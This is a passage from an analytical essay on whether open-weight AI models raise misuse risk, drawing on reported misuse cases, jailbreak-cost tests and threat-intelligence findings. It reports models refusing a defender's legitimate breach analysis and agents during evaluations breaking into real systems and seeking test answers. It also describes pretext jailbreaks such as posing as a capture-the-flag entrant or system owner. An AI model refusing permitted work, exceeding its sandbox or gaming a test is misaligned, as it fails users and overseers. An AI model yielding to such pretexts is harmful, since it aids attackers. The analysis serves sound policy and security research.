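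Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what a closed developer can see. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. It also describes people who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in Combs, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, 2026).

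The five biological cases involved infectious diseases and possible gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or bacterium new or stronger abilities. In one case, a user asked for help making a virus more harmful, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got around regional access controls and took other steps to hide the purpose of their research.

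Anthropic could find these people because their requests passed through its computers. It investigated, banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It passed information to the authorities and to other companies where it thought this appropriate. If the same researchers had run an open model in their own lab, the model's developer could have done none of this.

The cases also show how hard it is to judge a customer's purpose. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as saying that those involved "are working scientists" and that it does not assert "that they intended harm". Anthropic did not name them or their institutions. Someone studying how a virus might become more dangerous may want to build a weapon or prepare a vaccine, and may send similar requests either way. Anthropic's evidence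 is therefore of people doing dangerous research with Claude while evading its controls, not of planned bioterrorism.

The safeguards also did not keep out these users, who reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not allow it and used it until someone noticed. A company can report only the misuse it finds, so the five cases do not show how many it missed. A banned scientist can also download an open model the same day, though it may be less capable. Monitoring was valuable because it interrupted this work and alerted others to it, but it does not prevent misuse.

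The disclosure also distorts any comparison of open and closed models. Misuse of closed models is more likely to become public because open developers mostly cannot publish reports of this sort. A long list of incidents involving Claude partly reflects Anthropic's efforts to find them.

### How well closed safeguards hold

Attackers often get past the safeguards on closed models as well. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* gives developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. When attackers had ten attempts to get around a model's safeguards with specially designed inputs, they succeeded about half the time. The rate had been falling, but only slightly.

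A test from July 2026 found very large differences between companies' safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, reports running the same attacks on four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Its software automatically combined known kinds of jailbreak and sent several hundred thousand prompts. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

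FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. An attacker who has one can keep asking, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may work once by luck. FAR.AI then estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same software to find a universal jailbreak.

It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breaking either model cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

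These sums measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with one set of tools, so they are not market prices. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and says that finding no universal jailbreak in its tests does not certify a model as secure. Its figures also assume a low-effort attacker, and experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The low figures are therefore more informative than the high one. Someone with $58 could very probably have misused Grok 4.5, but the $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 does not show that the model is safe from attackers with less money.

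Anthropic's misuse report offers limited support for the more favorable of these results. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the company says extra safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber work. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period the report covers, and attackers who could get what they needed from an older Claude model had little reason to try it.

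FAR.AI tested no open models, so its results do not measure how much worse they would have done. According to the summary of a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, in *State of Jailbreaks*, testers broke every system they tried, and open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Jailbreaking a closed model also gives an attacker less than having its weights would. The attacker still has to send every request to the developer, who may notice, ban the account or fix the weakness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* treats this as the main difference between a jailbroken closed model and an open one. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already use defences against each class. Google and xAI could presumably adopt these defences, and customers could then no longer use the weaker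 version.

Keeping the weights private lets a company protect a model well, but doesn't compel it to spend the money to do so. Banning users also has practical limits. In one cybercrime case in Anthropic's report, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. Identity checks do little to prevent this because the account belongs to a victim.

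An attacker who meets a refusal can also try another company's model. FAR.AI concludes that safety depends heavily on which capable model within reach has the weakest safeguards. In July 2026, that could have been a closed model, and an attacker willing to spend a few dozen dollars on Grok 4.5 would have gained less from a new open model of similar ability. If Google and xAI matched the best safeguards, however, the weakest would probably be on an open model, and its developer could not change the copies people had already downloaded. Better safeguards on closed models would therefore make the second premise truer and make publishing weights matter more.

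### GLM-5.2, DeepSeek and the choices of their developers

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, made the most direct comparison of an open model with a closed one. The Next Web reports that the open model, GLM-5.2, refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge that serves both ordinary science and weapons. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a model's safeguards matter as much as its capability.

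SaferAI used GLM-5.2 through the service of its developer, Z.ai, so the test compared two companies' services rather than the effects of open and closed release. No user had removed any safeguards. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse these tasks and put filters in front of it, but either it had not done so or its measures did not work. The difference in results reflects what each company chose to block. An open model can come with refusals, as OpenAI's gpt-oss does.

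Openness may still have influenced Z.ai's choices, because a company that plans to publish the weights has less reason to build in refusals that users can delete. Z.ai may also simply care less about safety. The Next Web notes that it published no safety framework (a document that sets out how a developer will test for dangers and respond to them) for GLM-5.2. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, according to the 2025 update. One test of one model cannot separate these explanations. A better test would take one open model with strong safeguards and measure its refusals on the developer's service, as downloaded, and after a determined user had modified it.

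The result also bears on the narrower question of whether publishing GLM-5.2's weights made it more dangerous. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and changed nothing else, customers would have met no more refusals than SaferAI did, but Z.ai could still have monitored them and tightened the rules later. For this model, publishing the weights therefore limited Z.ai's options for future safeguards more than it removed working ones.

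The same caution applies to tests by CAISI, a US government center. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's open models complied more often than the American comparison models with harmful requests that used a jailbreak. It also tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Outsiders could more easily hijack the agents built on DeepSeek's models by planting instructions in something the agent would read. The hijacking result matters mainly to a firm choosing a model, and both results compare Chinese developers with American ones.

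Safeguards also vary among open models. In an assessment completed in July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. If that is correct, Z.ai had improved on its rivals in some respects, although its model still permitted the tasks that SaferAI set. CAISI adds that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Such an improvement therefore does much more to protect an honest firm from outside attackers than to stop a dishonest user from harming others.

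The same is true of the separate filters that some companies now publish. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital or a bank can put it in front of an open model to get part of the protection a closed service offers, but an attacker will leave it out.

### Safeguards that might survive release

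Researchers have tried to build protections into a model's weights so that hostile users cannot easily remove them. Most have aimed to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge ("unlearning") or resist attempts to retrain it. The 2025 update reports that users can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. Other researchers have changed how a model internally represents concepts such as violence, but people who know how to fine-tune a model can often undo that too.

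The explanation seems to be that these methods hide knowledge more than they erase it. Casper and colleagues say that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that fine-tuning with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make removing them burdensome. That would still help against an attacker with little money or skill, as long as nobody uploads a version with the safeguards already removed.

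Filtering the training data has worked better, because it keeps the knowledge out of the model from the start. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. In one, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien is an author of the Casper paper too, so that paper is not an independent assessment of the study.

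Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI's researchers found that it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of the method matter, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much they spent on filtering, so nobody can say which details. Filters also have to handle many languages and texts that are harmful only in some contexts. A developer may discover a failure only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and then have to start again. It is also unclear whether a model could deduce dangerous facts from the harmless documents that remain.

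The results so far suggest that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field. It does little about simple tendencies, such as writing insults, or about very narrow scientific topics. Biology suits the method fairly well, because much of the most dangerous material is in specialised literature that most customers never need. A company can sell a programming assistant that knows little virology. An attacker could try to give the model the missing papers or train it on them, but would first have to find the right ones and know enough to recognise them.

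Hacking ability is much harder to filter out. A model that writes good programs has to know how programs fail, and the person fixing a flaw needs to understand it about as well as the person exploiting it. If a developer removed everything useful to an attacker, the model would lose much of its value for programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely tied to beneficial ones, and give offensive and defensive cybersecurity as their example.

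Another idea is modular training, in which the developer would confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, then delete that part before publishing the rest. The developer could still offer the complete model as a closed service to vetted customers. Isolating the dangerous knowledge is at least easy to imagine for virology, but for hacking the developer would have to separate the skill of attacking software from the skill of writing it. Filtering has the same problem.

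The developer of an open model that is good at hacking can therefore mainly choose whether and when to publish it. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change the plan. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Z.ai used the two weeks before publishing the weights to test and strengthen its controls, and gave different users different levels of access. During that time, Z.ai could filter, monitor and ban like any closed developer, and could still have decided not to publish the weights.

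## What attackers are known to have used

The third premise is that attackers turn to open models. In most cases from 2025 and 2026 where investigators could name the model, attackers had used a closed one, usually Claude, Gemini or one of OpenAI's GPT models. By mid-2026, several security companies were reporting that criminals were moving to open models. Nobody knows the true proportions, because developers of closed models can search their own services for misuse, but nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer. Still, the known cases show that the risk of being watched has not kept criminals, or even state hackers, away from closed models.

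### What Google and Anthropic saw on their own services

Google Threat Intelligence Group can see how hackers misuse Gemini, Google's closed model. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes how groups backed by North Korea, Iran and China used Gemini at every stage of an attack, from researching targets to extracting stolen data. One China-linked hacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it gave useful help after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition.

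An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as a student finishing a university project. It also pasted a script into the chat that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and this helped Google disrupt its campaign. If the group had run an open model on its own computer, it would not have revealed either to Google.

In February 2026, the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) linked some of this use to real attacks. One group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, then soon sent phishing emails to all of those accounts, which were mainly in Ukraine and the defence sector. But Google had not yet seen a state group gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

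The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Gemini, the researchers' own searches and the work of Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for victims. The researchers found criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They were highly confident that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini and did not name another. Investigators who have only the finished code often cannot tell which model helped write it, so cases like this one cannot show whether open or closed models are more dangerous.

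Anthropic has published similar cases. In August 2025, it described an extortionist who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to scan thousands of entry points to private networks for weaknesses. That November, it reported an espionage campaign, labeled GTG-1002, in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, adopt this approach.

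One of these attackers was a Russian espionage operation that public reports link to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer recognised it. The group presumably thought Claude was useful enough to risk exposure by using an American company's servers.

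These cases are not a full count. Anthropic says it picked the most notable ones, and neither company can see what the same attackers do with models that run elsewhere.

### Logs on attackers' own machines

Some evidence does not depend on a provider's monitoring. In June 2026, the malware analysis group OALABS published a study of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's similar agent, Codex. It had recovered the sessions from a hacked server that an attacker was using. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude then looked for exposed services and possible vulnerabilities, wrote the exploit code and checked that it had gained access.

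The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies. OALABS's own account, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, counts only ten policy violation notices across them, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. Most of these blocks came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The attacker eventually got a list of ideas anyway, including extortion and selling access, though Help Net Security notes that the logs do not confirm any profit.

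The security firm Gambit found a comparable case in Mexico. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that one hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and copy hundreds of millions of citizen records.

The broadest collection comes from Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, which studied AI sessions that attackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' summary of the findings, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), says the hackers used "mostly closed AI models". They could often get past a refusal simply by claiming that they owned the target or had permission to test it.

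But the method is biased towards closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* uses prompt logs that cloud-based AI leaves on computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, so it mostly covers people who use these programs. Even so, one Spanish-speaking attacker in the collection gave up on a model that kept refusing to attack an app and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. Talos does not name the uncensored model, but it may well have been an open model with its refusals removed. The case is a small example of what the third premise predicts.

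Another exposed set of files came from the developer of VoidLink, a sophisticated toolkit for attacking Linux computers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that its analysts first thought a coordinated team had made VoidLink. The files showed that a single developer had built it with TRAE SOLO, a paid programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. The analysts learned that AI was involved only because the developer had been careless. The case shows that the developer was willing to use someone else's commercial service, but not whether the model behind it was open or closed, since such a tool can run on either.

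### What criminals discuss and sell

Criminal forums are easier to search than attackers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, which covers 2025, criminals on these forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Cyber Daily reports that Gemini came second, followed by Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek is the only one of the five known mainly for its open models.

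A mention is weak evidence of use. People may name ChatGPT because it is famous, or because it has just refused to help them. Claude came last of the five, behind DeepSeek, yet it appears in most of the detailed attack cases above. People who name DeepSeek may not have downloaded its weights, because DeepSeek also runs its own chat service. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals using shared conversations on DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok to display fake repair instructions that led readers to install malware. The criminals needed the chat services' trusted web addresses, which they could not have got from downloaded weights.

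Check Point reviewed forum users' comments on both kinds of model and found that people at all skill levels were trying self-hosted models, which run on computers they control, to avoid bans and keep their work private. Some had installed uncensored open models and asked them for ransomware, programs that record keystrokes, and phishing kits. But they were disappointed with the results. They complained that the models made things up, and estimated that a good set-up would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months of training. A seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive" and still found commercial models useful.

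Check Point Research concluded that commercial models remained the productive choice even for people with openly malicious aims. It also cites figures from RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool, whose developers found that leading commercial models reliably wrote exploit code that compiled, for about $0.03 per vulnerability, while local models often produced broken code. Check Point's report is some of the best evidence against the third premise because it records attackers' own reasons for preferring closed models, but it is dated. The uncensored models it names were small and came out in 2023, and the forum posts predate GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, much stronger open models released in the summer of 2026.

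Criminals also sell AI services, and often advertise them falsely. The seller of Xanthorox described it as a custom-made, private and self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google's researchers found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, so anyone relying on the advertisement would have wrongly counted it as self-hosted. The researchers shut down the accounts and projects they could identify.

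One supposed hacking AI was an open Mistral model with an instruction to pretend that it had no restrictions. Experts from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University describe its leaked code in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. The advertised scanning and virus-writing features did not exist, and the service mostly summarised public articles on cybersecurity.

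Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that most sellers of criminal AI services resell access to jailbroken commercial models or run fine-tuned open ones, rather than training their own. The original WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, closed in 2023, and newer services under that name often pass requests to Grok, a closed model, or to Mixtral, an open one.

### Attackers who used open models

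The clearest case of state hackers using an open model dates from June 2025. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, attacked targets in Ukraine with malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. Most malware already contains the commands it runs, but LAMEHUG got them by sending a written request to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model generated Windows commands for gathering system information and copying documents. The malware ran these commands and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

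LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, however, probably with stolen access tokens, so APT28 did not run the model itself. Hugging Face could in principle have noticed the requests and blocked the tokens, much as a closed developer could. The requests also looked like harmless administrative tasks, which most closed models would probably have carried out. APT28 therefore chose an open model but did not use the privacy that makes open models hard to control.

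Other malware in Google's reports sent its requests to a closed model. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, asked Gemini to rewrite its code so antivirus software would not recognise it. HONESTCUE got Gemini to write code for its next stage, and PROMPTSPY used Gemini to operate the screen of an infected Android phone. (PromptLock, ransomware that also relied on a language model, was only a proof of concept.)

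Stronger evidence of private use comes from September 2026. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. He says that criminals and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models there, so the victims pay for the computing power. One was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. Installing a model requires its weights, so these were almost certainly open models. The practice also spares attackers the cost of hardware, one of the main obstacles to using a large open model.

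Attackers can also take over a model that someone else has set up. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to find exposed models, take them over, and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A company that runs its own model and leaves it open to the internet may therefore be giving attackers a model to use.

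The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that users of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied, and that some users removed the refusals themselves. A reseller advertised GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. But jailbreaking remained the most popular topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. People mainly need jailbreaks for models whose refusals they cannot remove, so interest in closed models seems to have continued alongside the growing interest in open ones.

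*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, reports a lasting shift in preference towards uncensored versions of Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. According to ReliaQuest, many forum users accept that these models are weaker than the best closed ones but use them because they answer predictably, can run privately and do not depend on a provider keeping an account open. ReliaQuest takes this as a reason to keep improving the safeguards on closed models, since attackers who move to a weaker model do worse work. That makes sense as long as the open models are much weaker, but an attacker who moved to GLM-5.3 after August 2026 gave up less capability than one who moved to an older model.

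Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) makes the strongest claim. Flashpoint monitored criminal forums and chat channels in the first half of 2026 and concluded that attackers can now run uncensored or custom models on their own machines, and that they have moved most of their production of malicious code and phishing there. It warns that defenders can no longer see this activity. The over 22 million posts it collected about AI and crime support its claim that criminals are very interested in AI. But Flashpoint cannot tell from posts how much work people do in private, and it sells the intelligence it recommends as a remedy.

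In July 2026, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* also notes that attackers had more options outside monitored services as open models approached the best closed ones in hacking ability. Both may be true if interest in open models grew before most attackers could use them well.

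### Stolen and shared accounts

Attackers who want a strong model without using their own name can also use someone else's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using software that pooled several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one to a ban mattered less. Another had tried to use a script that opened premium accounts and immediately cancelled them.

People who cannot do this themselves can buy access. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97% on underground markets, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. Bitsight found a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI. Its buyers paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and set a spending limit, and the owner of each key pays the bill. ReliaQuest saw a seller offer accounts from programmes that give verified security professionals looser restrictions on cyber work. The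 price rose from $140 to $600, although ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real.

This market weakens the third premise, because an attacker who can cheaply use the best closed model under a victim's name needs an open one less. The attacker's identity is hidden, but the provider can still read the requests and cancel the key. If closed developers shut this market down, some of its customers would probably move to open models.

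### Why closed models dominate the known cases

CBS News points out that misuse of Claude comes to light partly because Anthropic runs the service. Every count of known cases therefore overstates closed models' share of misuse to some extent.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose attackers run 1,000 campaigns in a year, 400 with closed models and 600 with open ones. Investigators detect 30% of the closed-model campaigns, or 120, and 2% of the open-model campaigns, or 12. Closed models then appear in 91% of the known cases, although attackers used them in 40% of all campaigns.

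If 100 of the closed-model campaigns switch to open models the next year and detection rates stay the same, investigators find 90 campaigns with closed models and 14 with open ones. Closed models' share of known cases falls only from 91% to 87%. The total number of known cases falls from 132 to 104, so AI-assisted crime appears to decline although it has only become harder to detect.

Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the ones in this example are made up. If known cases involve closed models ten times as often as open ones, most campaigns use open models only if investigators are more than ten times as likely to detect a closed-model campaign. If they are three times as likely, attackers use closed models in about 77% of campaigns. A detection bias alone therefore doesn't show that most campaigns use open models.

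It also helps to compare kinds of evidence, because they do not all miss the same things.

| Evidence | Who used it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a provider's service | Google Threat Intelligence Group, Anthropic | Other providers' models and all private use |
| Logs that attackers exposed | OALABS, Cisco Talos | Careful attackers, and programs whose logs nobody looks for |
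| Malware that contacts a model | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Models that helped to write the malware but that it never contacts |
| Forum posts | CrowdStrike, Check Point Research, Bitsight, Flashpoint, ReliaQuest | Attackers who do not post, and whether those who do post use what they discuss |

Forum counts can also change for reasons other than the level of crime. Mentions of ransomware on the forums Bitsight followed fell by 49%, which Help Net Security attributes partly to police takedowns and criminals moving to closed channels. Check Point says the most capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. These attackers may also be the best able to run a large open model.

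Even the evidence that relies least on providers shows attackers favoring closed models. OALABS found its logs on a server, and the forum users whom Check Point quotes had tried both kinds of model. So until early 2026, closed models were probably the main choice of attackers who used AI for serious work. The later evidence is less clear. Open models had become much stronger, and several companies saw interest in them rise, but a large move to private machines would be the hardest change for investigators to detect.

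### Break-ins without an attacker

A model can also do harm when nobody intends it. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations that testers had set up incorrectly. In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The 55 documented cases in the study that Kommersant describes also include trials in which AI agents left an isolated test environment and compromised real systems.

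Anthropic kept its weights private throughout, so private weights do not prevent such accidents. The safeguards in a closed service mostly protect against misuse by customers, but here the developer or its testers were running the model.

But the models did not necessarily break in because they were closed. They were good at hacking and had tools and a route to the internet, and an equally capable open model could have done the same in the same test. Companies with the most capable models, which are mostly closed, also run many tests of this kind and sometimes publish the failures. Someone whose open model broke into a stranger's computer might never notice, and would have little reason to announce it.

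## Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

The fourth premise is that attackers gain more from an open model than defenders do, even though both can download it equally easily. In cybersecurity, this is probably true where victims are slow to fix their software, and may be false where they are quick. The best measurements so far come from a closed model that only selected defenders could use, and they suggest that those defenders benefited. Nobody has made the same measurements for an open release.

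### What the balance depends on

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term "offence–defence balance" to military studies, where it means how much each side must invest to win. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the idea to the publication of research, including trained models. They ask what attackers and defenders would have had without the publication, whether each side has the skill to use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to use what others publish but not to discover it themselves.

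The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that most attacks take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. This is a counterpart to the usual argument that an attacker needs only one flaw.

The same tool can help either side, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The defender finds each flaw with probability d and fixes it at once. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, independently of the defender, and breaks in if they find at least one that the defender missed. The chance of a break-in is then 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰.

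| Who has which tool | Defender finds | Attacker finds | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a weak tool | 10% | 10% | 61% |
| Both have a fair tool | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Both have a good tool | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| Both have a nearly perfect tool | 99% | 99% | 9% |
| Defender good, attacker fair | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Defender fair, attacker good | 50% | 90% | over 99% |

The attacker gains when both sides move from weak tools to fair ones, because each side then finds many flaws that the other misses, but the defender gains when both move from fair tools to nearly perfect ones, because few flaws are left. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes a 2019 study by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who also found a range in which further investment by both sides helps the defender.

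The example assumes that the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. A tool that finds flaws is much less useful to a defender who cannot keep up with the repairs. If the defender with the nearly perfect tool fixes only half of what it finds before the attacker arrives, the chance of a break-in rises from 9% to over 99%.

In 2026, many open-source maintainers could not patch serious flaws as fast as they received reports of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and that they had patched 75. The number was low partly because many of the reports were recent. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses working on their own code moved faster, and used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more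 than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code. People still have to check such patches and get users to install them.

The balance also depends on who can afford a defence. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make it worthwhile to attack niche and custom-built systems, which criminals used to ignore because each one took too much manual work. Many owners of such systems presumably have no security team. A free model saves them the price of the software, but they still have to pay for computers to run it and people to act on its findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools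 because there is no standard way to check their quality. This is less of a problem for attackers, who can tolerate a tool that often fails.

For these reasons, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect attackers to gain in the short term, though they think the same technology may eventually make good defence more widely available. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is less definite. He expects AI to give defenders more products, and more complex ones, to protect, but says it may also help them design products with fewer weaknesses.

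*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes experiments in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. When a successful defence had to keep the service running, the two sides' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so these contests do not show that attackers must win. But the attackers had only 15 minutes, which is often too little for an attack with several stages. A real attacker can take weeks, and the defender may not know that an attack has begun.

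### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The best-known case of an open model helping a defender is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents stole credentials and reached internal datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was open or closed.

To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face's staff needed to show a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' APIs, but the requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

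The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents built on the model reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, while Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. But it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

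On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off, and they had gone looking for the answers to the test. Both the attacking models and the models that would not help the victim were therefore closed. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* uses this to argue against the claim that open models are the dangerous ones and that well-guarded closed models provide protection.

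The case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model available in July 2026 could do the work instead. Another defender, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to analyse exploit code. The software developer Simon Willison thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe (*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026).

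But one case cannot show which side gains more from open models overall. Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers who got past the model's limits simply by saying that they wanted to protect their company. Nobody knows how many attacks the model has assisted, so nobody can compare that harm with the help it gave Hugging Face.

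The model also did not prevent the break-in, but helped the company understand it after the company's AI-based monitoring system had detected it. A defender may not need the most capable model for that job. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to make sense of an attack by stronger models. But to find a flaw before an attacker does, a defender probably needs a model about as good as the attacker's.

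Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it specialises in AI and had the engineers and computers to set up a large model during a crisis. A small hospital would probably have had to pay another company to run the model, which would have meant sending that company the stolen credentials.

Finally, the blocked requests do not prove that open weights were necessary, because a closed developer can lift such blocks for customers it trusts. OpenAI had run a programme for this since February, but added Hugging Face only after the attack. Hugging Face would have needed separate permission to make such requests to Anthropic's models.

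### Vetted access to closed models

Vetted access means that a developer checks who a customer is before offering a stronger model or looser safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded such programmes in 2026, but they gave access to different people.

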